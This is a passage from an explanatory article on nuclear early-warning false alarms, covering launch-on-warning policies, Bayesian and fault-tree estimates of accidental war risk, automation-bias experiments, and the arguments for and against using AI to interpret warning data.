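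Losing a radar makes it harder to check a satellite's report, so a false alarm in the area it covered could last longer. An attack on a radar can also be a reason for nuclear use, since Russia's doctrine counts attacks on sites that its nuclear response depends on among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. Ryabikhin was already concerned in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that Russian and American officers had stopped talking to each other, which makes it harder to clear up a mistake.

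China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack, in keeping with its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces now describe a move towards what Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike", which means launching missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. China has built hundreds of new silos, as well as infrared satellites and large radars, and has practised such launches. The encyclopedia article *Launch on warning* traces the idea through editions of a Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, since 2013. The 2013 edition treats it as compatible with the no-first-use pledge, because the enemy would have fired first.

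That reasoning holds only if the warning is true. A country that launches on a false alarm has used nuclear weapons first, whatever it intended. China also has much less experience with false warnings than the United States or Russia, or at least has published much less about it. The Pentagon expects China to keep only part of its force at this level of readiness, which would limit the pressure on its leaders.

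### Proposals to drop launch on warning

The simplest proposal is for governments to promise not to fire until a nuclear weapon has exploded on their territory. In the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, and the Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin urged the US and Russian presidents to give up launch on warning together and stop exercises that rehearse it. They argued that each side has forces that can survive a first strike, so neither needs to fire early to deter the other. In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), Kimball makes the same case and proposes extending the promise to all nuclear-armed states.

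Another proposal would separate the decision from the launch. Admiral James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it "decide under attack" in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2019). A president could choose a response while missiles were in flight, but US forces would carry it out only later. He wanted to avoid both launching on a false warning and failing to respond to a real attack. His idea resembles the Soviet preliminary command, since both let leaders act at once without doing anything irreversible.

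Other proposals would change the weapons. One is to take missiles off high alert, or de-alert them, by adding a physical delay, such as storing warheads separately, so that nobody could launch within minutes. Perry and others would scrap the American ICBMs because they are the only US missiles that a president might have to fire quickly or lose.

Opponents reply that this invites a first strike. If Russia knew that American ICBMs would stay in their silos until warheads landed, it could plan to destroy them there. The threat of an early launch means such an attack might hit only empty silos. Blair describes a 2019 study in which Chambers and colleagues at a Pentagon-funded institute even saw some benefit in the risk of a hasty American response, because it would make Russian planners less confident of controlling a war.

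A further objection to de-alerting is that in a crisis both sides might hurry to make their missiles ready again, and the first to finish would have a brief advantage. Each could also mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. This is a serious argument against storing warheads separately, but a much weaker one against a promise to wait, which leaves the missiles ready.

How much the United States would lose by waiting depends on which of its other weapons would survive. It has 400 ICBMs and about 1,800 warheads that it can deliver promptly. If each ICBM carries one warhead, losing all of them would remove less than a quarter of that total, and an attacker would have to use at least 400 warheads, probably many more, to destroy them. The submarines at sea would be untouched. A Russian leader would gain little from such an attack, whether or not the United States launched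 the ICBMs before they were hit.

The command system is harder to protect than the submarines. Blair thought a few dozen well-aimed warheads could leave US forces with nobody to give them orders, and that the command network might collapse within hours even if the submarines lasted for months. He still wanted the US to abandon launch on warning, but he also wanted a command system that could survive an attack. Without one, a promise not to launch on warning might not be credible, and a president who feared losing control might break it.

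Launch on warning is a weak answer to the threat of a disarming strike. It works only if the attack leaves the president alive and in contact for about twenty minutes. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could hit Washington in half that time or less. An attacker might also set off warheads high above the silos every minute or so to keep the ICBMs from launching, a tactic called X-ray pin-down. An enemy capable of such a strike would surely try to prevent an early launch, so the option adds less to deterrence than its defenders suggest.

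Some defenders would rather reduce the danger while leaving the missiles as they are. A paper from the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, argues that other measures could greatly lower the risk of accidents without weakening deterrence much. Better sensors and more reliable contact between governments would help under any policy, but they would not remove the time limit, which comes from the plan to fire before incoming warheads land.

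A shared promise not to launch on warning alone would be hard to verify, as Cartwright and Dvorkin partly accepted. Each side would still be able to launch early, so an attacker could not be certain that the other would wait. This uncertainty would preserve some of the deterrence that opponents of the promise fear losing. The main change would be in what officers train for and what a president expects to do.

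Promising not to launch under attack would probably be riskier for Russia than for the United States, because Russia depends more on land-based missiles and usually has fewer submarines at sea. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* describes a long-standing fear in Moscow that American precision weapons and missile defences could leave too few Russian missiles to retaliate. The United States could drop launch under attack without waiting for Russia, since its deterrent rests mainly on submarines. Russian leaders would be more likely to follow if they believed Washington had also stopped planning to destroy their missiles on the ground.

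## How often false alarms occur and how likely one is to start a war

An option to launch early is more dangerous if false alarms are frequent and hard to recognise. The best public figures on their frequency come from the United States and are more than forty years old.

### Counting the alarms

Hart and Goldwater reported that in 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level of conference call, and 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Over those eighteen months they held only four threat assessment conferences, the next level up, and they had never held a missile attack conference.

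GAO lists five threat assessment conferences for the same period because it adds the alarm of 6 June 1980, but NORAD's own yearly totals support the senators' four. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, printed those totals:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
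|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Popular accounts often say the United States had 1,152 false alarms from 1977 to 1984. That figure is probably a count of display conferences on possible threats. The table lists 999 of these conferences through 1983, which would leave 153 for 1984.

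NORAD did not regard these as false alarms. It used that term only when a display showed missiles about to hit territory it defended and no such missiles existed. Duty officers dismissed most possible threats through ordinary checks, before anyone senior had to make a decision. There was about one threat assessment conference for every 170 of them.

Marsh treated all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and wrote that in each case the sensor site had no sign of a launch. That claim can't be right for two of them. In October 1979 the radar site had reported the falling rocket body, and in March 1980 Soviet missiles had taken off. Odom, who listened to the March call, recorded that it ended after five minutes, once officers had placed the impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

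The number of possible threats recorded rose sixfold between 1977 and 1983. Marsh gives three reasons for the rise: NORAD had more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Even a test launch that intelligence had predicted was recorded. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that the equipment was getting worse.

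The zeros after 1980 are also ambiguous, because NORAD had both repaired its computers and changed its procedure. By then, according to Marsh, its commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm a warning. An error that led to a threat assessment conference in 1979 might therefore not have led to one in 1983. Later figures would help to settle this, but NORAD has not released any since the mid-1980s, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

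### Why most warnings are false

If attacks are rare enough, most warnings from even a very accurate sensor will be false. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Let A mean that an attack is under way and W that the sensor gives a warning. There are two ways to calculate the chance that both are true:

P(A and W) = P(W) × P(A given W)

P(A and W) = P(A) × P(W given A)

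Setting these equal and dividing by P(W) gives Bayes' rule:

P(A given W) = P(A) × P(W given A) ÷ P(W)

Warnings are either true or false, so P(W) is the sum of the two kinds:

P(W) = P(A) × P(W given A) + P(no A) × P(W given no A)

P(A) is the base rate, also called the prior, which is the chance of an attack before anyone considers the warning.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false warning on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. In ten million days, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false warnings. The chance that any one warning is true is therefore 99 in about 10,100, or about 1 per cent, although the sensor is right on more than 99.8 per cent of days.

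If a second sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both would detect the same 98 of the 100 attacks. Both would give a false warning on the same day on one quiet day in a million, or ten times in all. When both sensors warn, the chance of a real attack is therefore 98 in 108, or 91 per cent.

A fault shared by both sensors removes most of this gain. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's false warnings comes from a computer that handles the data from both, so that both appear to report an attack. There would be about 1,000 false double warnings instead of ten, and the chance that a double warning is true would fall to 9 per cent. If every false warning came from the shared computer, the chance would be 1 per cent, the same as with one sensor.

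Something like this happened in June 1980. One multiplexer at NORAD produced all the false numbers, so missiles on a second command post's screen did not confirm those on the first. The direct sensor feeds showed no missiles, which was much better evidence of whether an attack was under way. In the example, if one sensor warns of an attack and an independent one detects nothing, the chance of an attack is only about 1 in 10,000.

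### What a crisis changes

A crisis makes an attack more likely before any warning arrives. Suppose the daily chance rises to 1 in 1,000. A two-week crisis would then carry a chance of attack of about 1.4 per cent, which many people would think low for a confrontation like that of October 1962. The sensors are exactly as reliable as before, but the same evidence now means something very different:

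| Evidence | Chance of a real attack on an ordinary day | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor warns, an independent one detects nothing | 0.01% | 1% |
| One sensor warns, no other evidence yet | 1% | 50% |
| Two sensors warn, with the shared fault | 9% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors warn | 91% | 99.9% |

Taking a warning more seriously in a crisis would be reasonable, but false alarms may also become more common, as they did when the Air Force hurriedly turned radars towards Cuba in 1962. If the false alarm rate rose fivefold, the chance that a warning from one sensor meant a real attack would fall from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. An officer who allowed for the danger of attack but not for the extra false alarms from hastily arranged equipment would be far too confident that the warning was real.

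NORAD's rules may have encouraged this mistake. Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence, its general estimate of how likely an attack was, the same weight as a satellite or a radar. Positive indications from any two of the three justified high confidence. During a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, perhaps for weeks, so a false alarm from one sensor would be enough. With the illustrative numbers above, "high confidence" would mean 91 per cent on an ordinary day and about 50 per cent in a crisis.

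Blair added that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, for fear of sabotage or jamming. This was sensible up to a point, because an attacker might well try to disable the sensors first, but it would also have turned some ordinary equipment failures into false warnings.

### How sure is sure enough

How certain an officer needs to be before raising an alarm depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an intelligence analyst deciding when to alert a leader. The analyst revises the probabilities as each signal arrives, estimates how the crisis might develop, and compares the harm from a false alert with the harm from a late or missing one. The model also accounts for response time, since a warning that comes too late to act on is of little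 use.

They applied it to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Analysts at the time misinterpreted an important piece of evidence, the Japanese fleet's radio silence. The probabilities of the possible attacks were fairly low, but the consequences were so serious that the calculation could still have been useful to the people in charge.

The trade-off can be simplified to one inequality. If p is the chance that an attack is real, L is the loss from failing to act in a real attack and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. This is the same as:

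p > C ÷ (C + L)

If losing the bombers would be 1,000 times worse than starting their engines needlessly, a 0.1 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify starting them. SAC's crews could therefore reasonably act on a warning that was 99 per cent likely to be false. Launching missiles on a false warning would start a nuclear war, while waiting would do a country fairly little extra harm if its submarines could still retaliate. A launch is therefore justified only if an attack is close to certain, and a warning from one sensor in a crisis would leave the probability far below that.

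### Wallace, Crissey and Sennott

In the 1980s several researchers tried to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps from a warning to a launch, using NORAD's false-alarm figures. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers seemed to expect to adopt it in a serious crisis. Under that policy, they estimated, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

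Barrett and colleagues read the estimate as the chance of a serious alarm that officers could not resolve in time, which would put a leader under great pressure to launch. It is not a prediction that half of all crises would end in war, and it leaves out how often such crises happen. Interviewed in Banner's *Untrustworthy PALS* (1986), Michael Wallace dismissed the film plot in which an intruder walks into a missile silo with a machine gun, and thought there was only a very remote possibility that even one weapon would be released by accident.

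Marsh describes an earlier version of the model by Sennott and Crissey. They counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. Barrett and colleagues later used a similar calculation. If alarms take y minutes to resolve on average, and there are w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm lasts too long is e^(−w/y), where e is about 2.718. This formula assumes resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are less likely.

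The chance that an alarm will go unresolved for too long depends heavily on how much time there is to decide on a response. Barrett and colleagues list central values, based on the 1980s models, in their *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013). Alarms take 3.5 minutes to resolve on average. Under launch on warning, an American president would have about 20 minutes to respond to ICBMs and about 3 minutes to respond to missiles from submarines. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would bring 21 alarms. If all of them appeared to be ICBMs, the chance that at least one outlasted the decision time would be about 6 per cent. If all appeared to be submarine missiles, at least one would be practically certain to outlast it, and about eight would be expected to.

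Nobody has shown that the delays follow this pattern. Barrett and colleagues say the assumption is based mainly on mathematical reasoning, with little data to support it. The documented conferences were short. The one in June 1978 lasted seven minutes, the one in March 1980 lasted five, and the one on 3 June 1980 lasted about eight. But we can infer very little from so few cases about how often a conference would last 20 minutes.

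An unresolved alarm is also less dangerous than the model makes it appear, because time matters mainly when people find the warning credible. On 3 June 1980, 29 minutes passed between the first false display and NORAD's formal report that there was no attack. Judged by duration alone, this was long enough to count as a disaster, but officers disbelieved the display almost from the start.

### Marsh's two-sensor estimate

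Marsh's own estimate was far more reassuring because it assumed a policy the thesis calls launch under attack, in which the president fires only after both satellites and radar have reported missiles. A false alarm could therefore cause a launch only if both kinds of sensor were wrong at once. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year, at random times. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a launch order takes at least three to carry out, so a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first.

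A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that a second false alarm falls within the same 27 minutes as the first is 27 in 525,600. At one alarm a year, a double false alarm would occur about once in 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, Marsh allowed only nine minutes, which raised the interval to 58,400 years. If the president were willing to fire on one sensor, the wait for an accidental war might be as short as a year. Marsh presented the one-year figure as a lower limit, since an alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

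A false alarm from both kinds of sensor at once seems unlikely almost entirely because the calculation treats their alarms as independent. If there were one false alarm a year and one in 100 affected both kinds of sensor, a double false alarm would occur about once a century. Alarms also do not always occur at random. If they did, at one a year, the chance of a second within three days would be under 1 per cent, but in June 1980 the false displays returned after three days because the faulty part was still in use.

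### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

The most detailed published estimate for the United States and Russia is by Barrett and colleagues. They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The model adds the rates of two events when either would be enough, and multiplies the rate of the first event by the probabilities of the rest when several conditions must hold together. It treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate.

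Since most of the inputs are uncertain, the authors gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values. The main inputs were:

- **Crises.** The most likely chance of a US-Russian crisis is 2 per cent a year, based on one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, with a range from 0 to 6 per cent. A crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
- **False alarms.** Each country has as many as NORAD recorded in one of the years from 1977 to 1983.
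- **Evidence required.** In calm periods leaders need reports from two kinds of sensor. In a crisis, one unresolved alarm can be enough.
- **Leaders' decisions.** Faced with a false alarm at the highest level, leaders launch in a third of cases on average in calm periods and in half of cases during a crisis.

The mean estimate of the chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 2 per cent per year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. A second version, called "Safe Calm", excluded launches on false alarms outside a crisis, which lowered the mean to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

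They also modelled nuclear terrorist attacks that one country might mistake for an attack by the other. In the model, these attacks caused far fewer high-level false alarms than ordinary errors did, but they assumed that terrorists would not deliberately time an attack for a crisis.

The model can also be used to compare ways to reduce the risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If only one did so, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. It would also fall to 0.5 per cent if both countries took their forces off alert half the time and neither could tell when the other had done so. These comparisons are probably more useful than the totals, but they rely on the same weak inputs. For instance, the benefit from moving submarines depends on the assumed time for resolving an alarm.

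### Later work

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use the method to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, by studying the sequences of events that could lead to them. The analysis may also reveal dangerous sequences that nobody had noticed. But Hellman sees serious difficulties in applying the method to nuclear deterrence, and thinks a thorough assessment needs much more research.

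Hellman had earlier put the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at around 1 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues compare this with their own median of 0.9 per cent, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because Hellman's figure covers every cause of war and theirs covers only false alarms. If both were right, false alarms would account for nearly all the risk. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their figures for crises from Hellman.

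A study by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory compared this method with historical case studies, expert judgement and complex systems theory. In 2018 Baum and colleagues extended their modelling from false alarms to nuclear war in general. A 2016 report from the research organisation RAND found that the US government did not seem to consistently use any method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

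### Where the numbers come from

These models have the least evidence for the chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm, because no leader has ever done so and hardly any have faced the choice. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for past cases. If leaders have faced this choice n times and never launched, the average chance that the next one would launch is 1 ÷ (n + 2). They counted no cases during crises, which gives a chance of one half, and one case in calm periods, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives one third.

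Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his Cheget during the 1995 alarm. If he did not, the alarm was less serious than most accounts suggest, but excluding it would, oddly, raise the assumed chance of a launch from a third to a half. Even a third seems far too high for peacetime, because officers have readily dismissed alarms and a surprise attack would look implausible.

The study used the same method to estimate the chance that a threat assessment conference would lead to a missile attack conference. In a rough reconstruction, two countries holding threat assessment conferences at NORAD's average rate would have held about 63 in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If none led to a missile attack conference, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 65. If there are 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year, and a third of the cases that reach a leader end in a launch, the peacetime risk of a launch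 is about 0.9 per cent a year.

Halving the number of false alarms would barely change this result, because there would be half as many chances for one to start a war but also half as much evidence that people dismiss them safely. Barrett and colleagues noticed that their estimate did not fall in proportion to the alarm rate. The peacetime figure therefore depends mainly on the 37 years without a war and the assumption about leaders, and is a poor measure of NORAD's equipment.

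The crisis figure has a similar weakness. On average, the authors assumed a 2.7 per cent chance each year of a crisis and estimated a 1 per cent chance each year of a war starting by mistake during one. Together, these figures imply that more than a third of crises would end in an accidental nuclear war. That seems too high, though the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis cannot disprove it.

Secrecy makes these estimates harder to check. Barrett and colleagues had only seven years of American data and no comparable Russian figures, so they assumed the two countries' systems worked alike. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions, much of the modelled risk on the Soviet side disappears. But the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation thinks many false alarms probably remain unknown because the people involved wanted to avoid blame.

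### What surviving proves

The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is evidence against a very high risk, but it is too weak to distinguish between the estimates that people defend. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would count against a risk above 8 per cent a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They accepted that many readers would find even 8 per cent too high for this to be a useful test. The chance of getting through 37 years without such a war is 47 per cent if the annual risk is 2 per cent and 96 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so the absence of war would not be surprising at either level.

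Survivorship bias is a further problem, because only survivors can count near misses, and a war that killed everyone would never appear in their data. Suppose someone initially thinks the annual risk of such a war is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After 37 years of peace, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 33 per cent. But if nobody could have been alive to observe anything except peace, then on one view the peace is no evidence about the risk, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

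Not everyone accepts that reasoning. In a stock example from philosophy, a prisoner survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. The bias is also weaker if a nuclear war would leave many people alive, because survivors would remember the war and could count it. The war would still distort the record if it destroyed archives or killed the officers who knew how it began.

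The list of near misses contains only alarms that somebody stopped, because a false alarm that convinced a president to launch would have started a war. This bias has much less effect on the record of display conferences, of which there were hundreds each year, because duty officers recorded them long before anyone had to consider a launch. The record is therefore a fairly good guide to how often sensors and computers produce something that needs checking, but it is poor evidence of what a president would do with a false warning that nobody had managed to dismiss.

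## Whether people or machines are better at catching false warnings

In three of the four best-documented false alarms, people could dismiss the warning because other machines were working properly. The exception was in 1983, when someone had to rely mainly on judgement. Popular accounts still usually conclude that machines made the errors and human judgement caught them, and Harold Brown told Carter much the same in 1979.

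| Alarm | What went wrong | Contrary evidence | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data reached the live displays | Working satellites and radars had detected no attack | Compared the displays with the sensors |
| June 1980 | Faulty equipment put stray numbers into messages | The sensors had detected nothing, and the command posts' screens disagreed | Made the same comparison, then let the alarm run on |
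| September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds passed the software's checks | Faint telescope images showed no missile; radar could not yet help | Petrov doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles |
| January 1995 | Radar crews did not recognise a research rocket | The rocket's track led away from Russia | Waited for the track |

In 1979 and 1980, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the displays disagreed with the sensors and worked out which to believe. That took some skill, but a computer can make much the same comparison, and the message checks that NORAD added after June 1980 did part of this work automatically.

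Petrov is the best example of a person doing something the machines could not. He had little sensor evidence, and in effect he assumed that a five-missile attack was very unlikely to begin with. A programmer could have built the same assumption into the software, for instance by making it treat any attack of fewer than fifty missiles as doubtful, but somebody would have had to think of that in advance. Petrov applied it within minutes. He also distrusted the system for reasons that were not among the computer's inputs, though he was far from certain that the warning was false.

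In 1995, radar tracking showed that the warning was false, and the crews helped mainly by waiting. The original failure was a human one, because Norway's notice of its rocket launch had not reached the right people.

The record also overstates people's role in catching false warnings because computers check the signals first. Computers reject most false signals before anyone sees them, so those errors never become alarms and go unreported, while people get credit for catching the rest. Even on the night of Petrov's alarm, Oko's computer rejected most of the objects it examined.

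A fair test would give people and machines the same ambiguous signals and count the mistakes each makes. No government appears to have published such a test for nuclear warning. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of alarms and from experiments.

### Hawaii and the Patriot batteries

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". No sensor had reported a missile. Staff at the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, investigated and published their findings that April.

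A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recording that imitated a call from the US military's Pacific Command. The recording repeated the word "exercise" several times but also included the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later reported believing the attack was real, though others on duty understood it was a drill. The officer clicked yes at the software's confirmation prompt, and nobody else had to approve the message.

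Pacific Command told the agency within a few minutes that there was no missile. But the agency had not prepared a message for withdrawing an alert, and the correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones.

The machines in Hawaii carried out the instructions people gave them. The human check only asked the same mistaken person the same question again. A second officer would have helped much more, since colleagues in the room knew the warning was false. The alert went to the public and not to anyone who could order a launch, so the case is evidence about how people handle warnings but doesn't show how close the United States came to war.

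In the Patriot shootings, machines made errors that people failed to correct. Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile because the criteria for that class were broad enough to include the descending Tornado. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working. The battery lacked its full communications, so it could not easily check with other units, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

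The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. An unidentified object on a Patriot screen was therefore far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile, and the Army didn't take enough account of this when training operators.

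The Tornado's crew would have had a better chance if the Patriot crew, like SAC in 1979, had had direct sensor feeds and several minutes to question the warning. The Patriot crew had one computer's classification and a minute to decide whether to accept it. People had formal control over the response in both cases, which suggests that the authority to overrule a machine matters less than having separate evidence and the time to use it.

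### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people act on a false warning or overlook a problem the machine has not reported.

In 1998, Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator for automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. An automated display falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that such a message would not be enough without other signs of fire. Many also remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Such false memories are especially worrying for nuclear warning, because commanders ask officers what else they can see, and an officer who expects confirmation may sincerely report signs that don't exist.

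More recent experiments have used AI advice. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from about 82 to 46 per cent, so wrong advice often misled even experienced specialists doing their ordinary work.

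Holbrook and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to a military setting. In two experiments, a total of 558 people looked at briefly shown images from a simulated drone, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

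Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make officers trust AI more than they would with no training.

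Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were the better judges, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people could not tell when to overrule it. Officers in a command post would face the same problem, since they would need to know which of the machine's rare warnings to disbelieve.

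The experiments probably overstate how readily warning officers would believe a false warning. Most participants had no military training, and none was making a decision that could help start a nuclear war. The officers of 1979 and 1980 doubted their screens almost at once, but they were used to odd readings and worked with equipment that GAO had criticised for years. Officers might find it much harder to doubt a system that had been right for a decade.

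A better machine reduces the danger only if its false warnings fall by a larger factor than people's trust in it rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system gives 100 false warnings a year and its officers believe one in 1,000. They will believe a false warning about once every ten years. A new system gives only five false warnings a year, but its officers have come to trust it and believe one in ten. They will believe a false warning about once every two years.

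Frequent false alarms carry the opposite risk, that people will start to ignore a real one, which worried Brown in June 1980. Commanders could partly control both risks by including realistic false warnings in training, so that officers regularly practise rejecting them. They would have to keep these exercises carefully separate from the live system, as the Hawaii drill and the 1979 test data show.

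### The case for AI in warning

Early warning has depended on computers since the first radar at Thule. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that warning systems already rely heavily on automation to alert operators quickly to possible missiles. Adopting AI would mean replacing programs that follow rules written by engineers with programs that learn patterns from data.

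*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the hopes for using AI in early warning. AI can process huge amounts of data quickly, which people cannot do under pressure, so it might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and give leaders earlier warning and more time to think.

Computers might have helped identify two of the historical alarms as false. In 1995, a computer could have compared Norway's notice of its rocket launch with the radar track in seconds. In 1983, the alignment of the sun, the satellite and the missile field was predictable long in advance, so a program could have warned Petrov that reflections were likely.

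Both remedies can be programmed without machine learning, though. AI would be most useful for signals that nobody has written a rule for. A program trained on decades of recorded sensor data might learn to tell the flicker of a real rocket from a reflection by small differences that engineers have not described. It would have many real launches to learn from, since governments regularly test missiles and launch satellites. The case for using AI to detect and identify rockets is fairly strong.

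### The case against it

Deciding that a detected rocket is part of a nuclear attack is a different task, and it has no real examples to train a program on, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another. Schwartz and Horowitz list this lack of data among the main objections. Designers would have to train the program on simulated attacks, so it would learn their assumptions about how a war begins. If those assumptions included a mass attack like the one in NORAD's 1979 software test, the program might rate a similar false display as very likely to be a real attack.

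A computer model can reinforce its users' beliefs without any machine learning, as a Soviet program of the early 1980s shows. The program, VRYAN, assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness, which biased its results in the same direction. A US intelligence review in 1990 connected it with Soviet alarm over the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983. A program like this is dangerous even if it never reports a missile, because it raises officers' estimate of how likely an attack is before a sensor reports one.

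Unfamiliar signals are a related difficulty. The moon in 1960, the mirror-like clouds in 1983 and the unusually large rocket in 1995 were all new to the equipment or its operators. People handled some of these badly too, but the Russian radar crews in 1995 apparently reported the missile as unidentified. Engineers can build a program to report uncertainty, but its confidence estimates are likely to be least reliable when the input is unlike anything in its training. Simpler machines already had this fault. Oko rated its false launches as highly reliable, and NORAD reported "high confidence" in a piece of falling debris.

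Testing can't easily show whether an AI system is safe enough. If false alarms occur at an average rate of r a year, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. T years without a false alarm therefore show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ T a year. Showing that serious false alarms happen less than once a decade would take about thirty years without one, and by then the hardware and software would have changed several times. Running the program on old recordings would be faster, but recordings contain only the kinds of strange signal that have already occurred.

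AI could also weaken the rule that two kinds of sensor should agree. If one program interprets both, a flaw in it can make both appear to confirm an attack, much as NORAD's multiplexer sent false warnings to several command posts at once. Combining more data improves accuracy in ordinary conditions but may create a single point of failure in a rare crisis. Boeing's 737 MAX had a simpler version of this weakness. Its automatic control software relied on one sensor at a time, and in 2018 and 2019 false readings caused it to push the noses of two airliners down until they crashed.

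It is harder to predict whether AI would give leaders more time to decide. If it could confirm or reject a warning within two minutes, a president would have more time to think, but military planners might use the saved minutes to make a faster launch possible. Faster decisions also leave fewer chances to notice a mistake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite as a warning, automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered most of its losses the same day, which would not be possible after a nuclear launch.

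An enemy might also tamper with the software or feed it false data. In war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could launch a cyberattack on an opponent's nuclear command network did so. This danger exists without AI, but a program that learns from data gives an attacker another way to interfere.

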